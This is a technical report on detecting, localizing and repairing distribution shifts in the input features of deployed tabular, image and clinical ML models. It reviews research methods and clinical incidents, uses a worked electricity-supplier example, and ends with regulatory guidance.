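### Explaining the loss without a full graph

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) needs only a rough ordering of the variables. The user divides the features into baseline variables W, such as demographics, and the remaining features Z. The method then splits the loss into three parts, caused by changes in W, in Z given W, and in the label given W and Z.

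It then looks for the features in Z that matter most. Without a graph, nobody knows how a change in one feature would affect the others. The researchers therefore construct a hypothetical shift in which a set of features s changes first and the other features keep their old relation to it. They measure how closely this reproduces the real effect across groups of rows with the same baseline values:

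v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²],

where Δ is the real change in a group's loss due to Z, and Δₛ is the change under the hypothetical shift. Suppose the real shift adds 10 percentage points to the error rate in flats and 2 in houses, and the two are equally common. A hypothetical shift in tariff that adds 8 and 2 points has a v of 0.96. One in floor area that adds 2 and 10 points has the right average but affects the wrong households, so its v is −0.23. Shapley values then divide the credit among the individual features. A similar calculation covers the part due to the label, but the method gives no feature-level breakdown for W.

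The guarantees require the two samples to overlap and the fitted models to be accurate enough. Under these assumptions, the engineer gets confidence intervals. In simulations, their coverage approached the intended 90% as the samples grew from 2,000 to 16,000 rows.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model was 70% accurate for general patients and 53% accurate for patients with heart failure, with 3,750 rows from each group. Most of the drop came from changes in the inputs. Nearly every variable's average differed significantly between the groups, but two of the 16 diagnosis codes contributed most, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. There wasn't enough data to tell which of the two mattered more. In a second test, a model of public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy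 in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. That drop came mainly from a change in the relation between the features and the label, and income was the most important feature.

Singh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the decomposition, later objected that it needs unrealistically large datasets. Their replacement, SHIFT, first uses a hypothesis test to check whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance. If so, it tests whether a change in one feature or a small set of features could explain the loss. A feature stays on the list of possible explanations unless the test rejects it, so a small sample tends to produce a longer list.

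Singh and colleagues used SHIFT on a readmission model whose accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly disadvantaged patients. The number of emergency visits best explained both the loss from changed inputs and the loss from their changed relation with the label. They note that this combination can indicate a changed definition, and the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. The supplier's faulty thermometer would produce a similar result, because it changed both the temperature column and that column's relation to demand.

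### Finding the features behind a concept shift

Concept shift may be the main reason models fail on new tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark, built from US census and traffic data, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They examined 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of these cases mainly to concept shift. Their detailed results differ slightly, with concept shift causing over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%.

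Most of these comparisons are between places. An income model lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that loss. When the researchers compared public insurance data from 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the drop, so the 80% figure may be too high for a monitor that compares the same customers from month to month. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features cause much of the concept shift, since local economic conditions affect income but aren't in the table.

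Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, developed a method called SGShift to find the features involved. Training separate models on the two samples and comparing them would combine the errors of both. SGShift instead keeps the existing model h and learns a correction from labelled query rows:

g(E_q[Y | x]) = h(x) + Σⱼ δⱼxⱼ.

For a numerical label, g can be the identity. For a yes-or-no label, g is usually the log odds, and h must be on the same scale. The program minimises the prediction loss plus λ Σⱼ |δⱼ|, which pushes most coefficients to zero. In the insulation example, the coefficient should be about −1 for coldness and zero for building age. The user can add products of features if the change might involve interactions.

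This linear version can miss the feature responsible for a shift. If the thermometer reads 0.3 too cold, demand given the reading falls by 0.9 in every row. The right correction is a constant, which the method doesn't attribute to any feature.

If the correction has a nonzero terms out of K candidates, and the features and loss meet some technical conditions, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most of order a log(K)/n, where n is the number of labelled query rows. This doesn't guarantee the correct list of features. The researchers add two variants to improve the list:

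- **SGShift-A** fits a second correction that applies to both samples, so that errors the model already made in the reference data don't count as a shift.
- **SGShift-K** adds a *knockoff* of each feature, an artificial copy that relates to the other features as the original does but carries no extra information about the label. A real feature makes the list only if it is consistently more useful than its knockoff.

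SGShift-K can control the false discovery rate if the knockoffs reproduce the features' joint distribution and an unchanged feature is equally likely to have higher or lower importance than its knockoff. Another guarantee limits the expected number of false flags over repeated draws of knockoffs, but it assumes that errors in different draws are independent. That assumption is doubtful because every draw uses the same labelled rows.

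To test the variants, Lyu and colleagues changed the relation between some features and the label in three healthcare datasets. They measured how accurately each method found the changed features by the area under the ROC curve. When few features had changed, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, the basic version between 0.79 and 0.92, and three other methods between 0.64 and 0.83. SGShift-K still scored at least 0.82 when more than 60% of the features had changed. In one dataset, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it found over half the changed features with 100 labelled query rows and over 85% with 500. The simulations favour the method somewhat, because the researchers altered labels by adding a term to the prediction scale, which is the kind of change SGShift fits.

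They also examined 87 cases in which an income model lost accuracy in another US state. In every case, a correction using fewer than half the features recovered 90% of the loss, and in many cases fewer than 5% of the features were enough. But a small correction can work even if the features it uses did not cause the loss, because one feature may stand in for another.

### Estimating the loss without labels

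The supplier gets its labels the next day, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a customer repays a loan. Until then, the engineer can estimate the model's loss from the inputs only if she assumes something about how the label has changed.

One such assumption is sparse joint shift, which Chen and colleagues study. The label and up to m features can shift, but the distribution of the other features given those stays the same. Suppose that in both samples, 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever. If 66% of older people in the query data have a fever, the share π of them who are infected satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.66, so π = 80%. If fever were equally common among infected and uninfected people, any π would fit.

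The general condition for a unique answer applies to every candidate set of up to m features. When the values of the candidate features and of the features that truly shifted are fixed, the distributions of the remaining features under the different labels must be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, fever meets this condition because it is more common among infected people.

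Their program, SEES, searches for weights that depend on the label and at most m features and that make the reference inputs match the query inputs. The researchers tested it on COVID-19 data in which 40% of both younger and older people were infected. In the query data, they raised the rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. Most columns shifted as a result, but the age column did not, so checking each column separately would miss the feature that defines the change. SEES identified age and estimated an accuracy loss of 16.7 percentage points, close to the true 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

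The estimate is wrong if the assumption fails. Suppose the new variant also causes fever in only 60% of infected people. If 80% of older people were infected, 50% would have a fever, and the same equation would give an infected share of 57%. On real shifts between states and years, the typical error in the estimated accuracy loss was 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Chen and colleagues write that SEES consistently beat both alternatives, but on the insurance data one of its two versions had a slightly larger error than the label-shift method (2.2 points versus 2.1).

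EPA, the method in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026), divides each column and the model's predictions into ten bins. It then finds the weights closest to uniform that give the reference rows the same share in each bin as the query rows. This avoids estimating the full ratio of the two distributions. Suppose cold days rise from 50% to 80% of the data, and the model is wrong on 20% of cold days and 10% of mild ones. If EPA matched only that share, cold rows would get a weight of 1.6 and mild rows 0.4, and the estimated error rate would rise from 15% to 18%.

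This works if the matched quantities capture the differences that matter to the model and if a single model could predict well in both samples. Insulation breaks the second condition, because no single forecasting rule based on coldness predicts well in both periods. EPA would estimate no loss, since no input has changed. It also matches columns separately, so it detects replayed readings only if they change the distribution of the model's predictions.

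EPA identifies the responsible features by matching different subsets of columns and picking a small subset that brings the whole table close to the query data. The researchers created 292 covariate shifts by splitting three datasets on one feature at a time, and made joint shifts by also changing the label's distribution. For joint shifts that raised the model's error by 0.15 to 0.21, EPA identified the right feature in 86% of cases, compared with 83% and 23% for the two versions of SEES.

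EPA's advantage was larger for estimating the loss. On census data from different states and years, where the true error was 0.24 to 0.34 higher in the query data, EPA's estimates were off by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for the alternatives. Amoukou and colleagues also report no false alarms on these data, but none were possible because every shift in that test was harmful.

### Comparing explanations of the predictions

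In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) look for changes in how the model uses its inputs. For each row, they calculate how much each feature contributed to the prediction, usually with Shapley values. They then train a classifier to tell the contributions in the reference data from those in the query data. If the classifier succeeds, the features it relies on are the ones whose influence on the predictions has changed.

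In the supplier's model, building age always contributes zero, so its large shift has no effect on the result. Coldness contributes 3C, so the thermometer fault moves its average contribution by 0.9, and the method correctly flags coldness. But colder weather moves that contribution by the same amount without reducing accuracy, and insulation doesn't change any contribution. Mougan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the method cannot detect concept shift from unlabelled data.

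It can also flag changes that cancel out. For example, if a model adds two features and the features swap distributions, their contributions change but the distribution of predictions stays the same.

The method is still useful for finding changes in how features depend on each other. In one simulation with 50,000 rows per sample, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on the columns gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on their contributions gave values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When the researchers applied an income model trained on California's 2014 data to 2018 data from other places, the contributions changed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. The score shows where the model behaves differently, but it doesn't estimate lost accuracy.

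### Deciding what to inspect first

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how much a wrong assumption about the source of a shift can distort an estimate of the loss. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one test, more users really were inactive. In another, a failed database join set activity to zero for half the users. The table gives the average error in the model's estimated F1 score.

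| Change | Assume no loss | Reweight the reference rows | Assume a fault that leaves labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When a fault and a population change were both present, each method did worse than assuming no loss in performance. Leest and colleagues instead use pipeline records to identify the faults and reproduce them in labelled reference rows. They weight those rows to match the current population, using only columns the faults did not affect. They then remove one fault at a time and call the resulting improvement that fault's *repair gain*. In their experiments, treating faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates, but the method cannot account for unrecorded faults.

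An engineer can build an inspection order on the same idea.

1. List the columns that have changed by more than chance explains, with the size of each change.
2. Apply each change to labelled reference rows and run the model again. If the predictions hardly move, put the column at the end of the list.
3. For the other columns, compare the new predictions with the original labels. The rise in error is what the change would cost if it were a fault.
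4. Inspect the columns with the highest estimated cost first.

Suppose the supplier's model also uses floor area and indoor temperature, with the weights below.

| Column | Shift in standard deviations | Model's weight | Added error if this is the only fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building age | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor temperature | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Floor area | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outdoor coldness | 0.3 | 3 | 0.81 |

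Sorting the features by how much their shifts increase the model's loss exactly reverses their order by size of shift. For a linear model, an offset increases the loss by (shift × weight)². Other models have to be rerun on the altered rows to measure the increase.

Faults can also partly cancel each other. If the thermometer adds 0.9 to every forecast and the floor-area fault subtracts 0.5, the added error is 0.4² = 0.16. Repairing the thermometer alone raises it to 0.25, and repairing floor area alone raises it to 0.81. The engineer should therefore also calculate the error that combinations of faults add, and avoid judging a repair until she has fixed the other known faults.

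Once query labels arrive, she can check the estimates against the measured error. In the first example, a thermometer fault should raise the error to 1.81. If the measured error is still 1, the weather has probably changed and the thermometer is fine. If the error has risen although no column changed, she should look for a concept shift, for example with SGShift. She doesn't need to repair building age right away, but she should do so before retraining, because the next model may use it.

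## Running feature-level monitoring on a deployed model

Monitoring has to run every day while the weather, customers and software keep changing. The methods described so far fit into an eight-step routine.

1. Choose a reference period in which the instruments worked and conditions resembled today's, such as the same month in earlier years. Keep it fixed, because a reference that moves along with the query data soon absorbs the fault.
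2. Set the window by adding known faults to clean data. Kulinski and colleagues suggest 500 rows as a starting point.
3. Test the table for a shift at a known false-alarm rate. Track missing values and the age of each reading separately.
4. Localise the shift with two methods that make different mistakes. A marginal test also flags columns that depend on the faulty one, while a test of full conditionals also flags its direct causes.
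5. Check for a change in the population by repeating the comparison within groups, such as flats and houses.
6. Inspect the software that produces the suspect columns, then the devices.
7. Repair the cause, correct the affected rows and recalculate every column derived from them.
8. Retest on new rows, looking at both the inputs and the model's error.

### An invented incident

Suppose that one week in February, new meter software starts adding one unit to every heating reading. The week is also half a unit milder than the training average. The engineer has 1,000 query rows, and the columns for coldness, heating and the bill depend on each other as in the earlier example. She first uses the training data as the reference, then switches to past winter weeks with similar temperatures. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic and the size of the Gaussian score difference, scaled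 by √Pⱼⱼ, both calculated from the exact distributions.

| Column | KS, training data | Score, training data | KS, similar weeks | Score, similar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldness | 0.20 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Heating | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Bill | 0.11 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

With 1,000 reference rows and a Bonferroni correction for 200 columns, the KS threshold is 0.095. Against the training data, the marginal test flags all three columns, and both methods rank the working thermometer first. Against the similar weeks, the marginal test flags heating and the bill, while the score test flags coldness and heating. Both tests flag only heating, so she checks it first. She still plans to check the other columns, because only the conditional test would flag a replayed column.

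In both flats and houses, the heating readings are one unit higher than expected for the temperature, so a change in the mix of customers doesn't explain the difference. She then looks for a software fault. Leest and colleagues list several that can shift a model's inputs or predictions, including failed jobs, timeouts while fetching features and traffic sent to a different model version. She runs last month's pipeline code on this week's raw readings and gets the same values as the current code, so the raw readings were already wrong.

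Technicians check 20 meters against a portable one and find that all 20 read one unit too high. The update log gives the date the fault began. The engineer subtracts one unit from every reading since then and recalculates the bills. When the manufacturer fixes the software, she stops subtracting, since the correction would now make the readings one unit too low. On new rows, neither test flags heating, and the forecast error is back to its earlier level.

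### Ordinary change over time

The incident was easy to resolve partly because the example treats rows as independent. Real readings taken close together are correlated. If each hourly reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and the correlation falls geometrically as the gap between readings grows, 1,000 rows give an estimate of the average only as precise as one from about 53 independent rows. A test at the 5% level that assumes independence would then report a change in the average about 65% of the time when there is none.

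Kulinski and colleagues ran into this problem with the energy, gas-sensor and COVID-19 data they used to test their flow. Each trial compared two neighbouring windows of a series, and half the trials contained a shuffled column. When the rows were in time order, the Gaussian test with the ordinary bootstrap raised an alarm in every trial, including those without a shuffled column.

They then introduced a time-aware bootstrap, which they call Time-Boot:

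1. Set aside part of the series as clean history.
2. Pick a random stretch of 2n consecutive rows from it, where n is the window size.
3. Treat the first n rows as reference data and the next n as query data, and calculate the statistic for each column.
4. Repeat this 500 times and set the threshold from the largest values.

The threshold now allows for normal changes between neighbouring periods. The table shows how often the Gaussian test with Time-Boot found the attacked column.

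| Data | Time order kept | Rows shuffled first |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.27% | 96.2% |
| Gas sensors | 2.27% | 75.0% |
| COVID-19 | 0% | 44.8% |

The researchers blame the higher threshold, but that can't fully explain the energy data. The published precision and recall imply that the test raised an alarm in about 44% of the clean trials but only 9% of the attacked ones. The clean history probably lacked some kinds of change that occurred in the rest of the series. The COVID-19 result also rests on little data. The researchers interpolated daily counts to half-hourly values, so their roughly 10,000 rows cover only about 208 days.

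More history would help, but it accumulates slowly. A year of hourly readings contains only eight separate stretches of 1,000 rows, so 500 random draws from it overlap heavily and provide little information about rare events. Time-Boot also compares neighbouring periods, so if the supplier's reference data are a year old, the engineer should put a year between the two halves of each simulated comparison.

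Another remedy is to test the differences between consecutive readings, as Kulinski and colleagues did before fitting their models. This removes slow trends but also hides constant faults. If a meter starts adding one unit to every reading, only the first difference after the fault changes. Known causes, such as temperature and holidays, are often easier to handle by choosing a reference period in which they were similar, as in the invented incident.

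An engineer can also reserve urgent alarms for shifts likely to reduce accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a label-free test that aims to identify such shifts for pre-trained tabular models. But Kulinski and colleagues conclude that telling a natural shift from an attack may be impossible without further assumptions.

### Repairing the affected rows

If the engineer knows exactly how the fault changed the data, she should reverse the change. Otherwise, she can drop the affected column and use a model trained without it, or replace the column's values with estimates (*imputation*).

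If the engineer leaves the heating fault in place, the readings have a mean squared error of 1. Subtracting one unit from each reading reduces this to zero. Predicting each reading from the temperature instead leaves the error at 1, because households' own habits have a variance of 1. The predictions also vary less than the reference readings. Adding random noise to them restores the reference distribution but raises the error to 2, so a correction can match the distribution without recovering the true readings. The engineer also can't use the bill to predict the heating reading, because the supplier calculated the bill from the faulty value.

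DF-Correct, the repair component of DataFix by Barrabés and colleagues, imputes values so that the query data match the reference data.

1. Delete the values in the flagged columns and fill them in three ways: from similar rows, by linear regression, and with random draws from the reference data.
2. For each version, train classifiers to tell the query rows from the reference rows. Keep the version with the lowest estimated total variation distance, and stop if this is below 0.1.
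3. Otherwise, select the query rows that look least like reference rows, up to half of them. If the distributions were equal, a classifier would label about half the query rows "query" by chance, so the program leaves the rest alone.
4. For each selected row, try many candidate values for the flagged columns, taken from the reference data and the imputed versions. Insert the set that the classifier considers most likely to come from the reference data.
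5. Retrain the classifiers and repeat, usually for only one or two rounds.

DF-Correct generally brought the query data closer to the reference data than 13 other methods did, although simple regression and nearest-neighbour imputation were competitive. The researchers also trained classifiers on repaired data from Musk2, a dataset about molecules, and tested them on the reference data. The table gives the classifiers' balanced accuracy.

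| Columns used | Original values | DF-Correct | Linear regression | Column mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired columns only | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.500 |
| All columns | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.961 |

DF-Correct preserved much of the information in the damaged columns. But when the classifier could also use the healthy columns, filling each damaged one with its mean worked slightly better, so an engineer should try the simplest repair first. These tests also differ from the supplier's situation, where the model already exists and must predict from repaired rows.

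DF-Correct can stop at a distance just below 0.1, whereas DF-Locate's limit for finding faults is 0.02, so a repaired table can trigger a new search. Barrabés and colleagues add that DataFix is designed for tables and requires too much computation for live streams.

The more serious danger is repairing a column that is correct. Suppose the engineer mistakes a real cold spell of 0.3 standard deviations for a thermometer fault and subtracts 0.3 from every reading. The earlier model that forecasts demand as 3C would then forecast demand 0.9 too low, and its error would rise from 1.00 to 1.81. DF-Correct would make the same kind of mistake, since it moves any flagged column back towards the reference data. Before changing any values, she should therefore have evidence of a fault from outside the comparison, such as a software log or a second instrument, and she should keep the original readings.

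### Attackers who alter several sensors together

The three-meter example showed that a thief who replays most of the meters together can make an untouched meter look corrupt. The same can happen in larger networks. Suppose 25 meters have normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, and a thief replays readings from the same past day on five of them. In the exact Gaussian calculation, the score statistic γ is 4.7 for each replayed meter and 0.32 for each of the others, so the ranking is correct. If the thief replays 20 meters instead, γ is 0.32 for each replayed meter and 4.7 for each of the five untouched meters, which therefore rank first.

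Kulinski and colleagues warn that an adversary who coordinates changes to several correlated sensors may defeat their test. They also assume that the adversary can't use readings from uncompromised sensors. A thief who can see the weather data could draw each false reading from the usual distribution of consumption at the current temperature. If consumption depends on nothing else in the table, the joint distribution stays the same and no test of distributions can detect the theft.

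The supplier needs a measurement that the thief can't alter. For example, it can meter the cable that feeds a group of households and compare the total with the sum of their readings, allowing for losses. A discrepancy would show that some meters are wrong, even if their readings are consistent with each other. Technicians would still have to find out which ones.

### Images and text

A list of changed features is usually unhelpful for images if the features are pixels. Moving a camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, and an engineer can learn little from a fault in a single one. Words are also poor features for text, because people can make the same request in different words. Engineers can instead calculate features with a clear meaning, such as brightness, camera model, message length or language, and test those like ordinary columns.

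Another option is to monitor an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each image or text. Embeddings can reveal changes in content, but their individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so finding the affected images or texts may be more useful than finding the affected features.

*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) localizes drift using two sets of images, labelled "before" and "after". In the paper, an image is affected if its content gives information about which period it came from. The method uses *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

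1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the images and train a classifier on it to predict the period.
2. For each image left out of the sample, take the classifier's score for "before". Compare it with the scores of the other left-out images that really came from before, and count how many are at least as low.
3. Turn this into a p-value. If there are 99 such images and one has a score at least as low, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 0.02.
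4. Do the same for "after" and keep the smaller p-value. A low value means that the image clearly doesn't fit one of the periods.
5. Repeat with new bootstrap samples and take the median for each image.

Keeping the smaller p-value makes false flags more common. With no shift, about 10% of the images in a single round would have a value of 0.05 or less, because an unusual score can rule out either period.

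Most older methods divide the images into groups and test each group separately, which leaves few images per test. The conformal method compares scores across all the left-out images. It was tested with 60 images per period, and 10 of the 120 images were affected. The version with a small neural network performed best on two image collections.

A harder test used photographs of fish that faced one way before the shift and the other way after it, mixed with unchanged images. No method did better than chance until Hinder and colleagues used 250 images per period, with 98 of the 500 affected. Decision trees worked best here. With enough bootstrap samples, an affected image scored higher than an unaffected one about 90% of the time. The best classifier therefore depends on the data. The researchers leave cases with very few affected images to future work.

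The result is a list of images, so somebody still has to find what they have in common. If nearly all of them came from one camera, that camera is the obvious place to look.

### Incidents in clinical AI

Input monitoring helped Clalit Health Services in Israel find the cause of a distribution shift. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes the case, which involved a Clalit model that uses 48 features to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, the monitoring system flagged a shift in the last recorded value of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. An investigation traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had introduced in March.

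The column's distribution kept shifting for 18 months, presumably because each patient's last value changed only after a new blood test. A short monitoring window can miss such a slow change if the reference data move forward with it. In a simulation of the effect after 18 months, risk scores were off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point for about 1%. So the alarm was correct, but the harm was small. The account doesn't give the number of false alarms, so we can't tell from it how reliable the monitoring was.

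Noori and colleagues found a different problem in a Bern intensive-care model that predicts organ failure. Even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A monitor that checks only the values would miss this because an old value can look normal, so it also needs a separate column for the age of each measurement.

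The inputs that shift are not always the cause of a drop in performance. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. Between the 2016 and 2020 risk scores, 19 inputs shifted markedly, and the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Retraining the model without the inputs suspected of causing the decline did not reduce the decline.

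Judging by the published figures, nearly all of the decline in precision came from a lower outcome rate, which may itself reflect changes in care during the pandemic. The programme always flags the top 10% of patients, but the share of all patients with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the model had kept finding the same proportion of these patients, precision would have dropped to about 14.4%.

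Clinical data also change when hospitals record the same facts differently. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists reagent batches, analysers and coding practices among the possible causes, and recommends reassessing a model's performance whenever its input mappings change. *Validation is not enough* tracks missing inputs, delays and the availability of each feature to find changes in hospital workflow.

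*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) notes that common monitoring tools don't distinguish a change in what a code means from a statistical shift. It proposes software to classify such changes but warns that staff may trust the classification too much and dismiss real alarms.

Retesting also requires cases from current patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that grade the output of other clinical systems. Repeating a test on fixed cases can show that the grader has changed, but not whether it is still reliable for current patients. The paper recommends adding clinicians' reviews of new cases.

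### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed input shifts in draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft as saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, such plans would also cover possible causes of performance declines, including shifts in input data, and how the manufacturer will correct problems.

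The FDA later asked the public how to detect and manage declining performance, including through changes in inputs and outputs. But Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency did not intend the request to signal proposed or final expectations. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's 2026 priorities and describes them as still to come.

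Hospitals meanwhile have to make their own arrangements. In November 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help develop a method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI advises buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The electricity supplier also needs to decide, before its first alarm, who can take its model offline, because finding a faulty column can take days and the model will keep making forecasts until then.
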